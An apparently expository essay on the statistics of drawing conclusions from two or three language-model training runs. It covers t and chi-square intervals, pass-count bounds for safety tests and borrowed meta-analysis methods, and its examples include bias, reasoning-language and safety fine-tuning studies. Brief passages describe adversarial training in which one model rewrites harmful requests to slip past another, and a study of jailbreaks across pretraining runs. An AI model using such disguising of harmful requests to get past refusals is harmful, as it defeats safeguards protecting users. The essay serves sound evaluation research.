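All three models answered the same questions, which the benchmark's writers produced from a few hundred templates, 264 of which appear in this test. Because the questions are shared, the spread between runs doesn't include the error from choosing them, so even the interval for the recipe's mean omits it.

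Han's other results allow a rough estimate of its size. A second measurement of the first run, on different hardware, gave an increase of 1.143 points. Han resampled whole templates to get a 95% interval of 0.16 to 2.27, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.54, or a variance of 0.29.

Some of this error will be specific to one run, and that part does show up in the spread between runs. But the spread has a variance of only 0.13, so if that estimate is about right, at least 0.16 of the 0.29 must be common to all three runs. Including the common part raises the standard error of the mean increase from 0.21 to between 0.45 and 0.58, which puts the mean less than two standard errors from zero.

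Whether to add it depends on the claim. The interval of −0.08 to 1.73 is right for a claim about this recipe's effect on a model's KoBBQ score, but too narrow for a claim about ambiguous social questions in Korean.

Han reports an increase of 0.57 to 1.24 points across three runs, presents these figures as point estimates, and notes that only the first run's increase is distinguishable from zero once the templates are taken into account. Han adds that "a single training run's value cannot be written as the effect", and declines to use the standard deviation of three runs to estimate how much training runs vary.

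In the same passage, Han writes that the effect of the style training "is resolvable", citing the 1.143 points and the interval that excludes zero. That is correct for the first run, which has the largest increase of the three, but it is easy to misread as evidence that the recipe's mean is above zero.

### A difference that three runs can establish

Han also trained three control models on the same 519 prompts, but with the original long answers instead of the short ones. These models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the base model, by 1.167, 1.302 and 1.278 points. The two groups of runs differ by 2.072 points on average, and their ranges don't overlap.

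A permutation test measures how often a random relabelling of the six runs would separate the groups at least this well. Of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, two give complete separation, one in each direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the value for Han's data. With three runs on each side, this test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the difference. Four runs on each side would lower the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03.

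A t-test can do better because it uses the sizes of the gaps, but it assumes that runs follow a normal distribution. The standard error of the difference is 0.215. A cautious version of the test, which allows the two recipes to vary by different amounts and uses only two degrees of freedom, gives an interval of 1.15 to 3.00 points. Han's template resampling gives 1.02 to 3.22 for the same difference. Each interval leaves out the error that the other covers, but with both errors combined the difference is still about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

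The study therefore gives strong evidence that the short-answer recipe leads to more stereotyped replies than the long-answer recipe. Whether it also leads to more than no training at all remains uncertain, because the study gives only weak evidence for that claim.

To find out which feature of the short answers was responsible, Han trained three more models on answers that were short but kept their hedges and clarifying questions. The share of ambiguous questions that the models answered at all changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points. A researcher with one run of this recipe could have reported a small decrease, a clear increase or a large decrease, depending on the seed. The standard deviation is 2.12 points, compared with 0.12 for the control runs, although the two recipes share their prompts, settings and base model.

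### How little three runs reveal about the spread

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also used three runs, each fine-tuning the same model to reason in Greek. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The article gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation.

This interval comes from the chi-square distribution. If $k$ runs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the quantity $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs there are two degrees of freedom, and the probability that the quantity exceeds a value $x$ is simply $e^{-x/2}$. The middle 95% of the distribution then runs from $-2\ln 0.975$ = 0.0506 to $-2\ln 0.025$ = 7.378. Solving for $\sigma$ at each end gives

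$$4.4\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.378}} = 2.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4.4\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}} = 27.7.$$

The interval is lopsided because three draws from a wide distribution will sometimes land close together, but three draws from a narrow one will almost never land far apart. A standard deviation of 27.7 points is hard to believe for a benchmark on which the model scores about 75%, but ruling it out requires general knowledge about fine-tuning, because the three scores alone are not enough.

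Uncertainty about the standard deviation also affects any plan for a larger experiment. The Greek study estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the estimate of 11 falls to about 3 at the low end of the interval and rises to about 400 at the high end.

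Han's study has a similar problem. Two later training stages taught the model to avoid stereotyped answers and to include financial warnings, and Han trained two models, one for each order of the stages. Their rates of stereotyped answers differed by 4.83 points. To judge this gap, Han repeated the first of these stages twice and found a standard deviation of 0.79 points across the three runs.

A gap six times the standard deviation is only borderline significant here. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ × 0.79 = 1.12, so t is 4.31, almost exactly the critical value for two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.05. Even that p-value assumes that both orders vary from run to run as much as the retrained stage did. Han concludes that the two models clearly differ but does not claim that the order of training is the cause.

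### With only two runs

With two runs, the critical value rises to 12.706, as it did for two monkeys. The standard error is half the gap between the runs, so the 95% interval extends 6.35 times the gap on either side of the runs' average. If Han had stopped after two runs, the result would have depended heavily on which two they were.

| Runs used | Increases (points) | Average | 95% interval for the recipe's mean |
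|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.241, 0.565 | 0.903 | −3.39 to 5.20 |
| First and third | 1.241, 0.663 | 0.952 | −2.72 to 4.62 |
| Second and third | 0.565, 0.663 | 0.614 | −0.01 to 1.24 |
| All three | 1.241, 0.565, 0.663 | 0.823 | −0.08 to 1.73 |

The second and third runs alone give a p-value of 0.051, lower than the 0.06 from all three, because their results happened to be close. The prediction interval for the next run is even wider, extending 11 times the difference between the two runs on either side of their mean. Based on the first and second runs, it would extend from −6.5 to 8.3 points.

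The next table gives the width of each interval as a multiple of the observed standard deviation $s$.

| Runs | Recipe's mean | Next run | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 s | ± 15.6 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | ± 5.0 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | ± 3.0 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | ± 2.4 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |

The third run is by far the most valuable addition, since it narrows the first two intervals by more than two thirds. The table also shows that, with three runs, the average has to exceed 2.5 standard deviations to show that the recipe's mean is above zero, and 5 standard deviations to show that the next run will probably be above zero too. Han's average is 2.25 standard deviations, which is below both thresholds.

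Some effects are far beyond these thresholds. In the Greek study, the base model wrote a median of 1,010 words of reasoning per question, while the three fine-tuned runs wrote 132, 148 and 152. The prediction interval for a fourth run is 91 to 197 words, so it would almost certainly also write much less than the base model. These three runs are enough to establish an effect this large, although they provide almost no information about small differences in accuracy.

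### When every run passes

The Greek study also measured whether the models reasoned in Greek, so that Greek-speaking users could check the reasoning. The typical reasoning text was entirely Greek in all three runs. The standard deviation is therefore zero and the t formula gives an interval of zero width, even though three runs can't establish that every future run would have the same result. The study warns that low variation is partly true by definition when a score is at its maximum.

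Safety tests often produce results like this, because a developer trains until the model passes. The sensible approach is to count runs, in the way that researchers count animals to bound typicality. Suppose first that the test is perfect, so a run passes if and only if it is safe, and let $u$ be the share of the recipe's runs that are unsafe. Three random runs all pass with probability $(1-u)^3$. The largest unsafe share that is compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the probability 5%:

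$$(1-u)^3 = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} = 0.63.$$

If three out of three runs pass, up to 63% of possible runs could therefore still be unsafe. If two out of two pass, the upper bound is 78%. A developer needs 29 passes in a row to lower the bound to 10%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Evaluators already use this arithmetic for responses. The Greek study found that none of 1,000 reasoning texts from the base model were in Greek, and concluded that the true rate was at most 0.3%. The bound is tight because there were 1,000 texts, but it applies only to the model that wrote them.

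Real tests are imperfect, and the typicality formula can take account of that. In the monkey experiments, $a$ was the false-positive rate. The matching error in a safety test is that an unsafe run passes. If safe runs always pass, the lower bound on the share of safe runs after $k$ straight passes is

$$g = \frac{0.05^{1/k} - a}{1-a}.$$

The chance that an unsafe run passes a safety test is often unknown, and nobody sets it the way a neuroscientist sets the false-positive rate, usually at 5%.

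| Chance that an unsafe run passes | Safe share after 2 passes | After 3 passes | After 29 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | at least 22% | at least 37% | at least 90% |
| 5% | at least 18% | at least 34% | at least 90% |
| 10% | at least 14% | at least 30% | at least 89% |
| 20% | at least 3% | at least 21% | at least 88% |
| 30% | no bound | at least 10% | at least 86% |
| 40% | no bound | no bound | at least 84% |

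If an unsafe run has more than about a 37% chance of passing, three passes no longer put an upper bound on the share of runs that are unsafe. Three unsafe runs would then all pass at least 5% of the time (0.37 cubed is 0.05), so the result is compatible with every run being unsafe. For two passes, the threshold is 22%.

An unsafe run can easily pass a safety test. Suppose a developer counts a run as unsafe if it responds harmfully to 1% of requests or more, and passes any run that gives no harmful response to 100 test prompts. A run with a rate of exactly 1% passes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so three passes guarantee practically nothing. With 300 prompts, it passes only 5% of the time, and three passes guarantee that at least 34% of runs are safe. More prompts help, but no number of them can raise the guarantee from three runs above 37%.

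One of Han's runs fell near the threshold. The criterion for the stereotype-avoidance training, set in advance, required the model to decline to answer at least 93% of the ambiguous questions. Han tested one trained model under ten different arrangements of the answer options. It declined 92.81% on average, failing the criterion eight times and passing twice. If 92.81% counts as a failure, a run like this one has about a one-in-five chance of passing anyway. Two passes would then guarantee only that at least 3% of runs are safe.

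The formula also assumes that the test's errors are independent across runs. A test that omits a type of attack will pass every run that is vulnerable only to that attack, however many runs are tested. As with the shared questions in KoBBQ, extra runs cannot reveal an error that affects all of them equally.

### The next run, with fewer assumptions

The t intervals rely on a normal distribution, which three runs cannot check. A weaker statement needs only exchangeability. If the tested runs and the next one are exchangeable, each of them is equally likely to turn out the worst. With $k$ tested runs and one to come, the probability that the next is worse than all the others is

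$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 1/3 after two runs and 1/4 after three. Ties can only make it smaller. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

Applied to Han's runs, this gives a one-in-four chance that a fourth run would add more than 1.241 points of stereotyped answers, and the same chance that it would add less than 0.565. The range Han reports, 0.57 to 1.24 points, therefore has only an even chance of containing the next result. Reducing the chance that the next run will be worse than any seen so far to 5% requires testing 19 runs.

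The result does not measure how much worse the next run would be. It is also an average over all the sets of runs a team might have drawn. A team that drew three unusually good runs faces a higher chance than 1/4, but cannot tell this from the scores.

Ordinary research habits can break exchangeability. If a team adjusts its learning rate until the first run passes the safety test, that run is not exchangeable with the next one, because the team chose the learning rate to make it pass. Training five models and reporting only the best three also breaks exchangeability. In both cases, the next run will be worse than the reported ones more often than the formula implies.

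Comparisons between recipes also depend on exchangeability. The Greek study compared six models trained only on reasoning examples with nine that had a second stage of training on ordinary conversation data. The first group scored 6.9 points higher on average (permutation test, p = 0.0008). This was the only accuracy effect in the study that was distinguishable from the variation between runs.

However, the test treats the fifteen models as interchangeable, which they might not be, because they also came from different versions of the training data. Shuffling models only within the same data version leaves 16 possible arrangements and raises the p-value to 0.125. The article reports both figures and says that settling the question would require an experiment with balanced versions.

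### Retraining and resampling

Two recent papers on safety training deal differently with the cost of extra runs. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train two language models against each other. One rewrites harmful requests to get past the other, which learns to refuse them. They compare their method, DACE, with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three training runs of each on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

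On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the DACE models responded harmfully to 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6%, and the MAGIC models to 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1%. Yu and colleagues compare the difference in means, 12.83 points, with the larger of the two standard deviations, 1.55 points. They make the same comparison on other benchmarks and treat differences smaller than the standard deviation as noise.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but with three runs per method and the cautious t-test, a difference must be 2.5 to 3.5 times the larger standard deviation to be significant, depending on how much the other method varies. The paper describes its main safety margins as "one to two orders of magnitude" larger than the spread, but the margins it lists are only about 3 to 10 times the spread.

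The 12.83-point difference between DACE and MAGIC has a 95% interval of 8.6 to 17.1 points. The prediction intervals for single new runs don't overlap, at 3.4% to 10.3% for DACE and 12.0% to 27.4% for MAGIC, so someone who trains once with each method can expect the DACE model to score better on this test. When an effect is this large compared with the spread between runs, three runs support a claim about the recipe and even one about the next run, unless the recipe occasionally produces a quite different kind of model that three runs were too few to reveal.

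The result is less clear on a general-purpose benchmark of writing quality. DACE leads by 2.78 points, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 0.68. The paper describes this as a real improvement, but the cautious interval is −0.5 to 6.0, which includes zero. On harmless requests that look dangerous, the methods differ by 0.03 points, and the paper reports that DACE preserves the earlier method's willingness to answer. The interval for that difference is about 1.4 points either way, so a loss of one point is still possible.

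The runs also share a judge, Qwen3Guard, which decided which responses were harmful and had supplied the reward during training. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge one run of each method on the disguised requests, the rates were 25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC. A third judge, WildGuard, gave 25.7% and 46.7%. The gap between the methods was 13 points under Qwen3Guard, half a point under GPT-4o and 21 points under WildGuard. DACE kept its lead in nearly all the other comparisons, but a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 1.55 points does not reflect how much the judges disagree.

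In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on improved versions of their own answers to sensitive questions, so that the models would give safe help where they used to refuse. They applied this method only once to each of seven models, because retraining all seven with several seeds was beyond their budget. Instead, they had two of the trained models each answer the same 50 prompts five times, with a different sampling seed each time.

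For one model, a judge preferred the new answers to the original ones in 89.4% of cases, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over the five rounds. For the other, the figures were 70.7% and 3.1 points. Each model's five scores come from a single set of weights, so these standard deviations include no variance between training runs. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the exercise "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

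Their significance tests have the same limit. The main one is a t-test on three data points, one for each third of the evaluation prompts. The same model answered all the prompts, so the three points do not represent separate training runs. Further tests on individual prompts give p-values below 0.001 for nearly every comparison. These results are good evidence about the seven trained models, but each model counts as only one run in any inference about the method.

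The seven models provide some broader evidence, because each had its own training run. Five gave more helpful answers after the training, and two, both from the Mistral family, gave less helpful ones. If the method made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. Most of the five improvements were large. In the largest, the judge preferred the new answers in 90% of cases and the old ones in 9%. Only enormous variation between runs could reverse that result. Most people who have fine-tuned models would not expect so much variation, but they would be relying on experience with other models, since a single run gives no information about the spread between runs. For the larger Mistral model, where the judge preferred the new answers in 38% of cases and the old ones in 54%, a second run might well have reversed the result.

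The team could probably have retrained one of its smaller models, though retraining all of its models may have been too expensive. The paper reports that fine-tuning its largest, 70-billion-parameter model took about 19 GPU-hours and that smaller models needed proportionally less. Two more runs of the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken around five GPU-hours in total. The team would then have had three runs of one recipe, enough for a very rough first estimate of how much the recipe's results depend on the training seed.

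## Two or three clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they pool the results of several trials of one treatment in a meta-analysis, because they often have very few trials. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide, Röver and Friede, 2019) cites a review of the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical evidence reviews, in which half of the meta-analyses combined only two or three trials. The paper also collects 40 meta-analyses from the German institute that assesses new drugs, of which 21 combined two trials and 10 combined three.

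Adding patients to a trial does not show how much the next trial would differ, and the same is true of adding prompts to the test of a training run. Statisticians have simulated thousands of meta-analyses with few trials to find out which methods work when the spread between trials is hard to estimate. Some of these methods use outside evidence about that spread, which is also an option for training runs.

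### The random-effects model for trials

Let $y_i$ be the estimated effect in trial $i$ and $s_i$ its standard error. The random-effects model is

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, s_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true effect in trial $i$, $\mu$ is the average over all the trials that researchers could have run, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between trials. For training runs, $\tau^2$ corresponds to the between-run variance and $s_i^2$ to the within-run error.

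In medicine, "fixed-effect model" usually means that $\tau$ is zero, so every trial has the same true effect. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies*, call this the common-effect model. They reserve "fixed effects" for a model in which the trials' true effects differ and the conclusion covers only those trials. Fixed-effects inference about training runs uses the term in this second sense. They advise against the second model for trials, partly because a simple average gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. That objection does not apply to runs tested on equal numbers of prompts.

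### Three methods applied to two trials

The two RESPIRE trials tested an inhaled antibiotic against bronchiectasis, a chronic lung disease. They had the same design, comparing two dosing schedules with placebo. The outcome was the rate of flare-ups relative to placebo, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug. On the 14-day schedule, the ratio was 0.61 in the first trial and 0.83 in the second. On the 28-day schedule, it was 0.98 in the first and 0.55 in the second. The benefit was significant only on the 14-day schedule in the first trial and only on the 28-day schedule in the second.

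For decades, the standard method was the one that DerSimonian and Laird proposed in 1986. It first computes

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{s_i^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average of the trials weighted by $1/s_i^2$. If the true effects are all equal, $Q$ averages $k-1$ for $k$ trials, and the method attributes any excess to $\tau$. For two equally precise trials whose results differ by $d$, the estimate is

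$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{d^2}{2} - s^2\right\}.$$

On the log scale, the 14-day results differ by 0.308, so their sample variance is 0.047. Each trial's $s^2$ is about 0.031, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.047 − 0.031 = 0.016. The method then adds 0.016 to each trial's variance, averages the trials and uses the normal multiplier of 1.96. This gives a pooled ratio of 0.72, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.97.

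The method's weakness is that it treats $\hat\tau$ as known, and $\hat\tau$ is often zero even when trials differ. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, calculate that two equally precise trials give an estimate of zero 44% of the time even when $\tau$ is twice the trials' standard error.

The Hartung-Knapp method allows for this uncertainty. With weights $w_i = 1/(s_i^2+\hat\tau^2)$, its interval is

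$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\frac{\sum w_i(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum w_i}}.$$

If the trials are equally precise, this is the ordinary t interval on their results, calculated the same way as the interval of −0.08 to 1.73 for the three Korean fine-tuning runs. With two trials, $t_{k-1}$ is 12.7. The interval becomes 0.10 to 5.1 for the 14-day schedule and 0.02 to 29 for the 28-day schedule, so on the 28-day schedule the drug might prevent nearly all flare-ups or multiply them 29-fold.

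A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for $\tau$ that the analyst chooses before looking at the results. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which makes small spreads most likely and very large ones improbable. With a scale of 0.5, it puts about 95% of the probability on values of $\tau$ below 1. On the logarithmic scale of these ratios, $\tau = 1$ would mean that true effects span a factor of about 50, so this prior is only weakly informative and gives low probability only to implausibly large values. The analysis then averages over all values of $\tau$, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the data.

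Röver and Friede report the following intervals for the two RESPIRE schedules.

| Method | 14-day schedule | 28-day schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect ($\tau$ = 0) | 0.56 to 0.92 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 1.29 |
| Hartung-Knapp | 0.10 to 5.1 | 0.02 to 29 |
| Bayesian, scale 0.25 | 0.47 to 1.08 | 0.45 to 1.12 |
| Bayesian, scale 0.5 | 0.37 to 1.36 | 0.34 to 1.60 |

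The Bayesian intervals look reasonable, but the trials contributed little to the estimate of spread, $\tau$, used to compute them. For the 14-day schedule, the prior with scale 0.25 gave $\tau$ a median of 0.17 and an upper limit of 0.49. With the trial data included, the estimate was 0.15 and the upper limit was still 0.49.

### How often the intervals are right

Seide and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 2, 3, 5 and 10 trials, with 25 to 1,000 patients in each arm. The trials were either all the same size, or one was ten times larger or smaller than the rest. Variation between trials made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the total variance. The treatment never had an effect, so an interval that missed the true value was a false positive. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

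When there were few trials and their true effects differed, intervals based on the normal multiplier contained the true value less than 95% of the time in most scenarios, especially when trial sizes were unequal. In some extreme scenarios, coverage fell to 40%. The t-based adjustments raised coverage but sometimes made the intervals too wide to be useful. Bayesian intervals had better coverage than the normal ones in nearly all scenarios and were usually much narrower than the t-based ones.

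The exceptions were scenarios with very large differences between trials, where Bayesian coverage could also be poor. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) explain the reason in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, so it contains the true value too rarely when the true spread between trials is larger than the prior suggests.

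Testing each training run on thousands of prompts leaves very little within-run error. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of $\tau$ is then the standard deviation of the runs, and the coverage of the resulting interval follows from the t distribution. A nominal 95% DerSimonian-Laird interval would contain the recipe's mean only 70% of the time with two runs and 81% with three. The Hartung-Knapp interval would have exactly 95% coverage if runs were normally distributed. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, found that the Hartung-Knapp interval has worse coverage when trials differ in precision, which is seldom a concern for runs that all answer the same prompts.

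No method for combining a few trials is generally accepted, according to Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025) in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*. Huang, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, split each trial into subgroups, such as men and women, to gain degrees of freedom. With two trials, this gave shorter intervals when the trials differed considerably, and in their simulations coverage fell as the spread between trials grew but stayed above 95%. The equivalent for a safety test would be to split the prompts by topic. That looks risky when nearly all the variation is between runs, because all the topics within a run test the same weights.

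### Should two agreeing trials count for less than one?

Bender and colleagues think that the Hartung-Knapp method can be too cautious. In one of their examples, two trials of belatacept, a drug for kidney transplant patients, each found a significant benefit for kidney function, but the combined Hartung-Knapp interval was very wide. The Bayesian result was significant with a prior of scale 0.5 but not with one of scale 1. Bender and colleagues argue that since doctors and regulators draw conclusions from single trials, it should also be possible to draw conclusions from two.

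Their advice depends on how much the trials are likely to differ. If the differences are too large for an average to mean anything, researchers should describe the results without pooling them. If some differences are likely but an average still makes sense, the standard choice is Hartung-Knapp, or alternatively a Bayesian analysis if there is reliable outside information about $\tau$. With just two trials, researchers may assume a common effect unless there are strong arguments against it. They should then check the result by fixing $\tau$ at reasonable values.

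They also consider a benefit proven, though of unknown size, when two or more good trials find significant effects in the same direction. Neuroscientists reason the same way from two monkeys, although two successes out of two guarantee only that typicality is at least about a fifth. The stronger conclusion is reasonable if drug effects seldom vanish from one trial to the next, but the evidence for that has to come from other trials.

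*Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the comparison with single trials. An interval from one trial looks narrower than an interval from two because it is only for the effect in that trial, which is easier to estimate than the average over similar trials. Anyone who wants that average should allow for the spread between trials, even with data from only one. The paper calls a $\tau$ of zero an extremely strong and unrealistic prior.

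They replaced it with distributions of effects and of $\tau$ fitted to 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses of at least five trials each. The typical spread was roughly half the typical effect. In a simulated copy of the database, the usual interval from a single trial contained that trial's effect 95% of the time, but it contained the average effect over similar trials only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time when the trial's result was significant. Using the fitted distributions as priors raised coverage of the average to 93% for all trials and 94% for those with significant results.

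### Study twins

The case for assuming a common effect is strongest when two trials follow the same protocol. Röver and Friede call such pairs "study twins". They searched papers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2010 to 2019 and found 26 pairs with usable data.

In 19 pairs, both trials found significant effects in the same direction. In three, only one trial found a significant effect. In two, the effects were in opposite directions, but none of the four was significant. The two trials differed significantly from each other in four of the 26 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such pairs. Four or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but the p-values as a whole were consistent with no true differences. For 13 pairs with outcomes on a logarithmic scale, the estimated $\tau$ was 0.046, with an upper limit of 0.13. If $\tau$ were 0.046, the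 true effects in most trials would lie within about 9% of their average.

Twin trials therefore seem to differ very little. Röver and Friede add that the sample may be biased, since researchers whose trials disagree may not publish them together, or may not do so in a leading journal. A single pair also cannot reliably show whether twin trials differ, because even with $\tau$ at twice the standard error, the test for a difference would miss it 74% of the time.

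Two runs of one recipe follow a common protocol more strictly than twin trials do, yet the common-effect model fails for them. The three Korean runs differed by up to 0.68 points, about fifty times the difference between two measurements of the same model. Chance differences between patients can easily hide a modest spread between trials, but testing on thousands of prompts makes a similar spread between runs visible.

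### Borrowing the spread for three training runs

The three Korean runs raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.823 percentage points on average. If outside evidence fixed the between-run standard deviation at $\sigma$, the t distribution would no longer be necessary, and the interval for the recipe's mean would be

$$0.823 \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

The table compares results for two values of $\sigma$ with the ordinary t interval and with two Bayesian analyses, which use half-normal priors for $\sigma$ and treat every value of the mean as equally likely beforehand. None of these accounts for the choice of questions, and neither does the original t interval.

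| Between-run standard deviation (points) | 95% interval for the recipe's mean |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the three runs | −0.08 to 1.73 |
| Known to be 0.37 | 0.40 to 1.24 |
| Known to be 1.0 | −0.31 to 1.95 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.22 to 1.43 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | −0.04 to 1.68 |

The conclusion now depends on the borrowed value of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 0.73, the recipe significantly increases stereotyped answers, but above that the result is inconclusive. A claim about the next run would require $\sigma$ to be below 0.36.

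The three runs are too few to distinguish a true standard deviation of 0.37 from one of 1.0. Their standard deviation was 0.365, but if the true value were 1.0, three runs would still be at least this close together 12% of the time. A DerSimonian-Laird analysis would treat 0.365 as the true value and give 0.41 to 1.24, almost the same as the second row of the table. The second row is justified only if 0.37 comes from other evidence.

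Röver and Friede give a medical example of such borrowing. The GLOW trials, another pair of twin trials, tested a drug for chronic lung disease and found that it increased the air patients could breathe out in one second by about 100 millilitres. The two results were so close that the estimate of $\tau$ was zero, but its 95% interval reached 248 millilitres. An earlier review of 22 trials of a similar drug had found a $\tau$ of about 20. A half-normal prior with that scale gives an interval of 71 to 135 millilitres for the average effect. Even a scale of 50 gives 46 to 160, so the conclusion that the drug increases the air breathed out does not depend here on the exact number borrowed.

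### Where the number could come from

One way to estimate the between-run variance is to use other recipes in the same experiment. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with 16 combinations of design changes, using at least two training seeds for each. If two runs of a recipe differ by $\delta$, then $\delta^2/2$ estimates the between-run variance with one degree of freedom. Pooling 15 such pairs with five runs of the remaining recipe gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 in prediction loss. This estimate has 19 degrees of freedom instead of one, so the multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 12.7 to 2.1.

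Before repeating any runs, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the sizes of the effects, assuming that most of the changes did nothing. That estimate was about six times too large, which hid the benefit of one of the changes. The pooled estimate also relies on the assumption that all recipes have the same between-run variance. Sengupta notes that two seeds per recipe are too few to confirm this.

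The Korean study shows how much can depend on that assumption. Its control recipe, with long answers, had a standard deviation of 0.07 points in stereotyped answers, and its later training stage against stereotypes had 0.79. Borrowing 0.07 would give an interval of 0.74 to 0.90 for the short-answer recipe, but runs with a standard deviation that small would almost never differ as much as these three did. Borrowing 0.79 would give −0.07 to 1.72. Pooling all three recipes gives a standard deviation of 0.50 with six degrees of freedom, and an interval of 0.11 to 1.54. The pooled result is significant, but pooling assumes equal variances, and three recipes with equal variances would produce variance estimates this unequal less than 5% of the time.

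A more ambitious source for the estimate of spread is a study with many runs of a smaller model, such as the seventy-five pretraining runs that researchers have put through the same safety training. That many runs would make the estimate precise for that model, but there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to another model, property or training method.

The spread between runs depends on the property measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied widely over three runs, but the language of the reasoning did not vary. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three training seeds on 34 grammatical constructions under 96 training configurations. The gap between the best and worst seeds on a score derived from accuracy had a median of 0.020 but was at least 0.160 in a tenth of the cases. Constructions with large gaps tended to have lower accuracy. A spread measured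 on a behaviour that models have almost mastered may therefore greatly underestimate the spread on one they have only partly learned.

The spread between seeds can also depend on the training data. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model trained with four seeds on different versions of its early training text. On one benchmark, the standard deviation across seeds was 29% of the mean for one version and under 2% for two others. The developers suspect that the first version, a smaller collection of film subtitles, covered too little of the vocabulary the benchmark tests.

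The effect of scale on the spread between runs is harder to check because researchers repeat fewer runs as models grow. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five seeds for most of its models up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three at 163 and 431 million. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), repetition with independent seeds is uncommon in comparisons of models with billions of parameters. An estimate of the spread borrowed from small models will make the interval too wide if the spread shrinks with scale, and too narrow if it grows. An interval that is too narrow is the more dangerous mistake in a safety claim, so it makes sense to borrow an estimate on the high side.

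Recent Bayesian work on AI evaluation provides suitable methods, but not an estimate of how much training runs vary. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to share information between tasks, which makes estimates more stable for tasks with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies similar models to repeated tests of one fixed system and extends them to differences between configurations such as prompt templates. An analyst could replace the templates with training runs, giving each run its own rate of harmful responses drawn from a shared distribution. With only two or three runs, though, the result would depend mostly on the prior for that distribution, as it does with two trials.

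Medical researchers addressed this problem by cataloguing the heterogeneity found in earlier meta-analyses. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* is one of the works that Bender and colleagues recommend as a source of priors. It gives separate distributions of $\tau$ for different outcomes, types of comparison and medical fields. An equivalent for language models would need many recipes with at least five runs each, sorted by property, base model and training method. It would provide a range of plausible spreads for a new recipe instead of a single number. Van Zwet and colleagues warn that using even a good catalogue means treating the new case as a random draw from the old ones and ignoring whatever sets it apart.

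Such a catalogue would also have to include failed runs. In one of the billion-parameter comparisons from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, training failed for one of the three seeds, leaving two results. A spread calculated from those two would omit the run that differed most.

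## Seventy-five pretraining runs given the same safety training

Borrowing a between-run variance requires that someone has already trained many runs. For refusal, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with 75 pretraining runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it produces a base model with no safety training. The Korean and Greek fine-tuning studies each started from a single base model, so they could not show how much their results depend on the pretraining run.

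The base models come from *DataDecide* (2025), a public suite built to test how well small experiments predict which pretraining data will work best. It covers 25 text corpora and, at its largest size of one billion parameters, includes three pretraining runs per corpus that differ only in their seed. These 75 runs share the same architecture and training length, so here a recipe is identified by its corpus.

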